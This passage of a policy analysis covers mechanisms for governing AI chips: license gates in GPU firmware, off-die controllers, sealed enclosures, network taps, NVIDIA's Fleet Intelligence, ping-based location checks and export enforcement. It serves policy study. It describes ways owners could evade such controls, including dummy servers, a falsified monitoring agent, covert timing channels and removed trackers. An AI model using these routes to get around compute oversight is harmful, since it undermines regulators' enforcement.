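A controller is also easier to change than an off-switch embedded in the chip. The embedded switch's keys and circuits are permanent, so a flaw in them would last as long as the chip. An authority could replace a plug-in card that held a faulty controller, or update the controller's rules as training methods changed.

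One controller design could also serve several types of accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider this important because countries might agree to a treaty without years of prior joint work on hardware. But each type would need its own gate, and inspectors would need to learn each type's normal power use.

The more ambitious kinds of monitoring would need a much more powerful controller than a BMC. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell GPU. By AWS's figures, each GPU in a GB200 rack performs about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so the controller would need to perform about 26 trillion a second.

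### Licenses that depend on the controller's evidence

An authority could observe the GPU through an off-die controller and stop it through a license. The controller would send signed evidence to the authority, which would renew the GPU's license only if the evidence was satisfactory, much as in the scheme by Petrie and Aarne described earlier. The GPU would not need to authenticate the controller. If the owner removed the controller, the evidence would stop and the GPU would halt when its license expired, so this arrangement passes the removal test.

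An owner could still leave the controller in an idle server and run the GPUs in another, so the authority would need the registry of pairings or the power-pattern test described earlier.

The length of the license would limit how much a cluster could compute without its controllers. If the controllers were removed from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at the start of a week-long license, the cluster could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations before it stopped, nine times as many as Marin planned for its training run. A one-day license would reduce this to a seventh. Daily licenses would use up more than 1,800 fuse bits in five years, so the version with random numbers would be more practical.

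A peer check can react faster because a controller in the same server can renew hourly leases without contacting the authority. The GPUs would also keep running if the authority's service failed. Privacy is a weaker reason to prefer a peer check, since in either design the controller could examine the data locally and send out only a signed statement that the owner had followed the rules.

For most purposes, a license that depends on the controller's evidence looks better than a peer check, because the GPU maker has less to add and the gate has fewer weaknesses. A peer check seems worth the extra complexity mainly where GPUs must stop within about an hour of losing their controller but can't contact the authority that often.

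### Adding a gate to GPUs already in use

NVIDIA could probably add a gate to many existing GPUs with a firmware update, but it couldn't make every owner install the update. A regulator couldn't add the gate without NVIDIA, because the GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The code that begins the signature check is in permanent read-only memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, so nobody can change it after manufacturing.

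A natural place for the gate is the startup sequence of recent GPUs, which the Linux kernel documentation describes in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Once the FSP has started securely, the driver on the host gives it the location of the next program and the program's signatures. The FSP authenticates and starts the program, which then loads the main software for the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU. NVIDIA could make this program refuse to load the GSP's software without a valid license. The GSP could then count usage and halt the GPU when the allowance ran out. Whether it could do so reliably depends on details that NVIDIA hasn't published.

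Because the host supplies the program at each start, the update would need the same rollback protection as a peer check. The GPU would enforce this with a ratchet, a stored minimum version number that can only go up. A chip that shipped with permissive firmware will keep accepting that firmware until someone raises the minimum.

NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 attributes secure boot and rollback protection to a separate device that checks the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU starts, though Petrie cites the brief as evidence that the chip has both. If the ratchet or the license record is in that separate device, an owner may be able to replace the device. NVIDIA knows how to build stronger ratchets. Its guide for car computers, *Version Control and Anti-Rollback*, lists hardware fuses that protect software versions, including an "opt-in" fuse.

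The slow uptake of Hyundai's anti-theft update suggests that a regulator couldn't rely on owners to install the GPU update voluntarily. Petrie writes that governments could require the update by law or make future chip purchases depend on it, and that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. NVIDIA could also write future drivers that work only with the new firmware, though owners could keep using the old drivers.

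These incentives would work on a cloud company that wanted to buy more GPUs, but they would have little effect on owners of smuggled GPUs, who already have no warranty and buy outside legal channels.

The update would be more useful in an agreement that owners had chosen to join. Each GPU could send a signed report of its firmware version and ratchet setting. If the ratchet was irreversible, an owner who later left the agreement couldn't return to the old firmware, and the GPUs would stop when their licenses ran out. An owner might therefore hesitate to install the update, but others in the agreement would have good reason to insist on it.

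### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

An outsider could confirm an update more easily on some NVIDIA data center GPUs than on others. NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, supports the three latest generations, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The restriction may come from the service and not the chip, since the H100 can sign measurements of its firmware. Inspectors might need a different tool for Hopper.

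Hopper GPUs also have the least time left in frontier development. Blackwell servers reached AWS customers in 2025, so by the estimate that Petrie and Aarne use, Hopper GPUs would stop being useful for frontier development in about 2028 or 2029. If NVIDIA began work now and needed a year, the update would cover only the last year or two before then. The GPUs would remain useful for less demanding work after that.

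An update would have longer to take effect on Blackwell, but many of those GPUs are already in use with permissive firmware. NVIDIA could install the gate and raise the ratchet on Vera Rubin GPUs before selling them, so it wouldn't need the owners' cooperation. Every server that ships without these changes is one more whose owner would have to cooperate.

The older Ampere generation, which includes the A100, would need separate work because a different security processor authenticates the GSP's software.

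### NVIDIA's opposition to kill switches

NVIDIA opposes building any such gate. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out this position in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. PC Gamer reports that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors.

Reber argues that a kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compares it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its backdoor damaged public trust. He accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, but not permanent hardware controls.

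The worry about a single point of failure is justified. Outages are one risk, as discussed earlier, and Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. Backup keys and longer licenses reduce these risks but don't remove them. NVIDIA's own firmware key already carries some of the same risk, because a thief could use it to sign malicious firmware, though the thief would still have to get the firmware onto the GPUs.

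The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker. That chip gave the government access to private messages, whereas a license check doesn't need to reveal any of the owner's data. The check's design could also be public, so Reber's objection to secret backdoors doesn't apply. Foreign customers might still refuse to buy a GPU that another government could stop, even if they knew how it worked. Petrie argues that the gate might instead let NVIDIA sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

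Bill Foster, a US congressman and former physicist, disagrees with the company. He told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in NVIDIA's products, and that he wanted regulators to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" about tracking, while the industry's trade association was calling it "potentially infeasible". NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm this.

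The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, also points out that prototype location checks already run on H100s. All this is better evidence that NVIDIA could track GPUs than that it could stop them, since a chip can report its location without having a gate. American lawmakers haven't settled on requiring a gate. The draft Chip Security Act avoided mandatory kill switches, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

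NVIDIA has become more willing to require monitoring. In December 2025, it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, which was then optional and could not change how a GPU operated. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for American export audits.

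That makes optional software harder to distinguish from compulsory controls, but the new requirement still doesn't involve a gate. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Its software runs on the host and only reads data, so an owner who removed it would lose NVIDIA's approval but could still use the GPUs.

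## Can seals, inspection or remote checks make up for a missing binding?

Seals and inspections can largely make up for a missing binding in a data center whose owner lets guards in. Elsewhere they mostly produce warnings, which are useful only if someone can act on them. Remote checks can cover more GPUs for less money, but a GPU keeps running if its owner turns the checks off.

### How an enclosure detects an intruder

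A sealed enclosure could hold both the GPUs and an in-path controller, which sits on their main data path like the interlock described earlier. The owner would have to open the enclosure to bypass the controller, so the GPUs wouldn't need to check anything.

A common tamper-responsive design wraps the protected parts in a mesh, a film of fine, closely spaced wires. A small circuit inside constantly measures the wires' electrical resistance. Drilling or cutting through the film breaks a wire or joins two, and when the resistance changes, the circuit erases the secret keys. While the server is off, the circuit depends on a battery that will eventually run out.

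A physically unclonable function (PUF) can reduce the need for a battery. Like the GPU fingerprints described earlier, it turns small manufacturing differences into a number. If the film around the enclosure is the PUF, the controller measures the film's electrical properties each time it starts and calculates its key from them, so no key is stored while the power is off. A hole changes those properties, and the controller can no longer calculate the key. But heat and age also change the film slightly, so the calculation has to tolerate small differences. An attacker might be able to make a hole small enough to stay within that tolerance.

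Both methods protect the controller's keys, but a GPU without a gate doesn't need those keys. The owner can open the enclosure, take the GPUs out and connect them to an ordinary server. Tamper response therefore stops the GPUs only if it erases a secret they need, which requires a gate like those described earlier, or if it physically damages them. At $30,000 per GPU, a false alarm that destroyed eight of them would cost $240,000. Repair firms might also undo damage limited to the circuit board.

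Without a gate or deliberate damage to stop the accelerator, opening the enclosure only alerts an inspector that something is wrong, because the controller can't sign its next report.

### A working in-path controller

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-path controller built for a different purpose, which is to protect cloud customers' data from the cloud company when the accelerator has no encryption of its own. The prototype is a programmable chip that sits on the PCIe connection between the accelerator and the rest of the server.

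PCIe carries data in packets, each with a header that gives its type, sender and destination. The controller compares the header with two tables of rules, then does one of four things:

- It blocks packets from unauthorized senders.
- It encrypts or decrypts sensitive data, such as a model's parameters, and checks that nobody has altered it.
- It checks less sensitive packets, such as commands, for alterations but leaves them unencrypted.
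- It passes harmless packets through unchanged.

The same controller worked with five accelerators, three from NVIDIA and one each from Tenstorrent and the Chinese company Enflame. It needed an extra software component on the host but no changes to the accelerators' drivers or the AI programs. On an A100 running a 7-billion-parameter model, it increased the time to produce a full answer by 0.05% to 5.67%.

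These results support Petrie and Aarne's view that a company other than the GPU's maker could build an interlock, and that one design could serve several types of accelerator. A version for governance could presumably block every packet after a lease expired. Data that GPUs exchange over NVLink would bypass it, but it could still stop the host from sending the GPUs new work.

The prototype's design also encloses the controller and the accelerator in a sealed chassis. Pressure and temperature sensors monitor the chassis, and a root-of-trust chip regularly adds their readings to its signed reports. Wang and colleagues argue that this detects physical tampering, but they describe no attempt to open the chassis without setting off the sensors.

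The seal is also better suited to protecting a cloud customer's data than to enforcing a regulator's rules. A customer who learns that someone has opened the chassis can stop sending data, which keeps their secrets safe. But a GPU owner who wants to break the rules can use their own data, and once the chassis is open, they have an ordinary A100 that accepts work from any host.

### Cooling and repairs

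An enclosure around GPUs has to let heat out. Eight H100s alone produce up to 5.6 kilowatts. Air cooling needs large vents, which are hard to protect with a mesh without restricting airflow. Liquid cooling is easier to combine with a seal because the coolant can pass through two narrow pipes, though a leak inside would force someone to open the enclosure. Sealing only the controller would avoid most of the heat, but the owner could then disconnect the GPUs without breaking the seal.

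Repairs are a larger problem. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs, 5% of them need repair each year, and technicians fix them one at a time. Technicians would open enclosures 5,000 times a year, or about 14 times a day. Using larger enclosures would not change that number, but it would expose more GPUs each time.

| What each enclosure holds | Number of enclosures | GPUs exposed by each opening | Average openings per enclosure each year |
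|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 100,000 | 1 | 0.05 |
| An eight-GPU server | 12,500 | 8 | 0.4 |
| A 72-GPU rack | About 1,390 | 72 | 3.6 |

The enclosure would also have to be opened to repair faulty fans, pumps and cables. The authority could approve a replacement controller from a distance, but that wouldn't be enough for these repairs, because a technician might remove a GPU or install a way around the controller while the enclosure was open. Someone the authority trusted would have to watch the repair and reseal the enclosure.

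Single-GPU enclosures would limit the exposure, and the operator could swap a faulty unit without breaking its seal. But each one would need its own controller, and its NVLink connections would have to pass through the enclosure wall. Server-sized enclosures look like a more practical compromise. Operators could also wait until a server had several faults before opening it, though this would leave some GPUs idle.

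### Guarding the building

If someone trustworthy has to attend every repair, the authority might do better to guard the whole data center. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* takes this approach. This 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, describes how rival countries could check each other's use of AI chips with equipment added to existing data centers.

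The main equipment is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The system works as follows:

1. Taps copy the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers.
2. Each tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors. The owner sees the same output and can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. The owner stores the original traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, and records what it was for.
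4. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the owner supplies the matching data to an isolated cluster inside the data center.
5. At least three sets of computers in that cluster repeat the computation and check it against the agreed rules. The owner trusts one set, the inspectors another and a third party the last.
6. The cluster releases a verdict only if all the sets agree.

An owner who alters the stored data will fail the test because the data's hash will no longer match. Random sampling can be enough to catch fairly rare cheating. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,000 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

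Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya thinks it is too difficult to prove that a chip has no backdoors, and cites research that created one by changing the impurities in a chip's silicon. Even an electron microscope could hardly reveal it. Such a backdoor casts doubt on Petrie and Aarne's plan to scan randomly chosen controllers and compare them with a published design. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fiber, is much easier to inspect because it can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together.

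The taps are useful only if the owner can't route traffic around them or take the GPUs elsewhere. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the taps' cables, who enters the building and which devices they touch. Sensors check for suspicious radio or sound signals. Seals and PUFs provide extra protection, but the system never relies on them alone. Cankaya doubts that unguarded hardware will offer full protection against a highly capable adversary in the near future, if ever.

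Guards thus substitute for a binding by keeping the GPUs and the taps together. This works against an owner who wants to stay in the agreement and cheat in secret. Cankaya reasons that such an owner will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds the expected gain. A government that decided to leave openly could expel the guards and disconnect the taps, and its GPUs would keep working. The other side would know immediately, but only a gate in the GPUs could stop the GPUs from running.

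A hash might also fail to match because of an innocent hardware fault or software error, and Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation would quickly destroy an agreement. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate each mismatch. The working paper leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

### What network taps would cost

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost for a data center with 200,000 GPUs. The estimate, last updated in April 2026, starts with a unit of 256 GPUs that answers users' questions and produces about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, including formatting, that is 0.77 gigabits a second, so the whole data center would send roughly 600 gigabits a second.

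Cankaya then allows for 100 times as much traffic, or 60,000 gigabits a second. That takes 150 programmable chips, which handle 400 gigabits a second each, at $5,000 apiece and 300 optical transceivers at $450 apiece, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost $9.3 billion, so the taps would add about 0.01% to the cost.

Tapping the networks inside the data center costs more because they carry far more data.

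| Where the taps are | What passes through them | Share of the data center's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data center | Users' questions, the answers and administrators' commands | About 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data and saved models | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between GPUs | Gradients and other intermediate results, which the taps would only sample | 0.2–1.5% |

These figures leave out the guards. One hundred guards and inspectors at $100,000 each would add $10 million a year, or about 0.1% of the cost of Colossus 1. That is much more than the taps at the edge cost, but still small for such a large site. The same expense would be a much heavier burden on a company with a few hundred GPUs.

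Taps at the edge could in principle be enough, because a secret job's instructions have to come in and its results have to go out, but an owner could hide messages in the timing or labels of ordinary traffic. Cankaya guesses that countermeasures could limit this to around 100 bits a second, though nobody has tested the figure on a real data center. At that rate, smuggling out a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 350 years. Short text would be much easier to smuggle out, at about six tokens a second.

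Taps inside the data center are a second safeguard, but they also have gaps. The links between GPUs in an NVL72 rack are copper cables, which are harder to split than optical ones. A tap there would need help from the company that makes the switches or other signal-processing chips, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. A single group of Google's own accelerators can exceed 9,000 chips, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without crossing a tap placed between groups.

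### Dummy servers and hidden trackers

Occasional inspections are much weaker than permanent guards. In the Malaysian case that CNAS described, inspectors saw the real chips, and the smuggler moved them afterward. In an alleged smuggling case involving Supermicro servers, inspectors reportedly saw dummy machines while the real ones were elsewhere.

Dummy servers can fool an inspector who counts machines or reads serial numbers. They would fail if the inspector sent each GPU a fresh challenge, because a dummy has no genuine key to sign the answer with. The inspector would also have to rule out a relay to a real GPU in another building. But no test during a visit would prevent the Malaysian trick, because the test shows only where the GPUs were that day.

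Hidden trackers can follow a shipment between visits. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. Smugglers have reportedly found and removed some trackers.

A tracker in a box or a server isn't bound to the GPU, which works just as well without it. Its main protection is secrecy, so it becomes less useful once smugglers know to look for it. Even then, they have to spend time searching every shipment, and a tracker's last signal may lead investigators to the warehouse where someone removed it.

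### How NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence works

Remote checks avoid the need to visit. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service mentioned earlier, relies on an agent, a small program that the owner installs on each server. According to NVIDIA, it works like this:

1. The agent collects readings from the host, the GPUs, NVLink and the network, and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service.
2. It asks each GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to NVIDIA.
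3. The agent sends the signed measurements to a separate NVIDIA service, which compares them with the expected values for that firmware.
4. Fleet Intelligence shows the customer whether each GPU passed. It repeats the check every day, or whenever the customer asks.

The owner can't forge the second step without the GPU's key. But the service doesn't offer attestation on Hopper, so the owner of an H100 could alter the agent to report that the GPU was still in the building after it had been removed.

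Even a signed measurement doesn't show where the GPU is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses server readings and communication delays to track location.

The agent only reads data, so if someone deletes it or blocks its connection, the GPU stops sending reports but keeps running. Fleet Intelligence therefore provides only notice, and only if someone treats missing reports as suspicious.

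NVIDIA's requirement of November 30, 2026 for neoclouds outside the United States gives them a commercial reason to keep the agent running. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told CRN that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement will most influence companies like his, which want to keep buying GPUs through legal channels.

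The announcement left out much of what would make the requirement enforceable. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that NVIDIA gave no start date, list of covered GPU models or penalty for refusing. NVIDIA also didn't say whether the US government would get the data outside formal audits. But it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there.

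### Checking location by timing

A ping-based location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. The speed of light in fiber limits how far away the chip can be, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,000 km away. Answers to several servers narrow the location further.

Kuala Lumpur, for example, is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so a GPU in Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, even over a straight cable. Relaying the messages can only add delay, so it can make a GPU seem farther away but not closer. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would need something near the server that could answer for the GPU, such as a computer with the GPU's stolen key.

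Indirect cable routes and slow equipment also add delay, which limits the precision. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. An unexplained delay of 0.3 milliseconds can cause an error of that size. The method can therefore distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but can't reliably distinguish two data centers in the same city. It also can't show who is using a GPU, which matters because a Chinese company could rent one in another country.

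CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most thorough assessment of such checks. It assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software were among the methods that failed on security.

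Feldgoise and his colleagues then compared the costs of the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did, though this result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how smugglers behave. CSET recommends using both methods, with inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

CSET expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends a trial period in which companies can choose their own methods. It also wants one organization to track where each chip should be, even after a resale, and an independent third party to run the servers that send the pings. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet that last condition, because NVIDIA both sells the GPUs and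 runs the service that checks them.

### Who has to act when a GPU goes silent

A remote check that can't stop a GPU depends on a person or an institution to respond. For exported chips, that would most likely be NVIDIA or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls.

NVIDIA can refuse to sell more GPUs to a customer whose servers have stopped reporting, but that may not be enough. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), NVIDIA reportedly put the Singapore-based company Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving AI chips from other NVIDIA customers. Chris McGuire, an expert at the think tank, sees this as an example of the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies. NVIDIA would also lose revenue by cutting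 off a customer, which gives it a reason to accept weak excuses.

BIS has legal powers that NVIDIA lacks, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. The frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count would fill about 2.5 million servers of eight chips each. If every chip had a remote check and 1% of the servers stopped responding each year for innocent reasons, BIS would have 25,000 cases, or almost 70 a day.

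A rule could require the owner to respond first, perhaps within a week, by restoring the reports or explaining the fault with evidence such as a returned GPU. If that settled 98% of the cases, 500 a year would still need an investigator. Many of those cases would be in countries where BIS would need the local government's cooperation.

This procedure also assumes that the owner is a real business with something to lose. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) covers four federal cases in which shell companies and false paperwork allegedly helped move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips to China. A shell company can close when it is questioned. By then its GPUs may be in a country that won't admit American inspectors, where they can keep running without sending reports.

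Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence monitors. New checks are unlikely to find those chips, since their owners have no reason to install an agent. The checks could help more with future shipments if a GPU's first missed report led to a quick search, before the GPU had passed through several more buyers.

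Speed matters less in a treaty between governments, because each side knows where the other's declared data centers are. If one of those data centers stopped reporting, the treaty could give the other side the right to inspect it within a few days. The treaty would have to specify what happens if the owner refuses.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These might include regular location checks in which the chip contacts a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorization.

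The bill would make exporters partly responsible for noticing problems, though it is unclear whether a missed report would by itself count as credible evidence. Its draft did not require kill switches, so a chip could comply with the law by reporting its location and still keep running after the reports stopped.

Lawmakers were still considering the bill on November 30, 2026, according to Voltgrid News. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Meanwhile, exporters have needed a license since November 16 to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. BIS could make remote checks a condition of those licenses and refuse an exporter's next license if a check goes unanswered.
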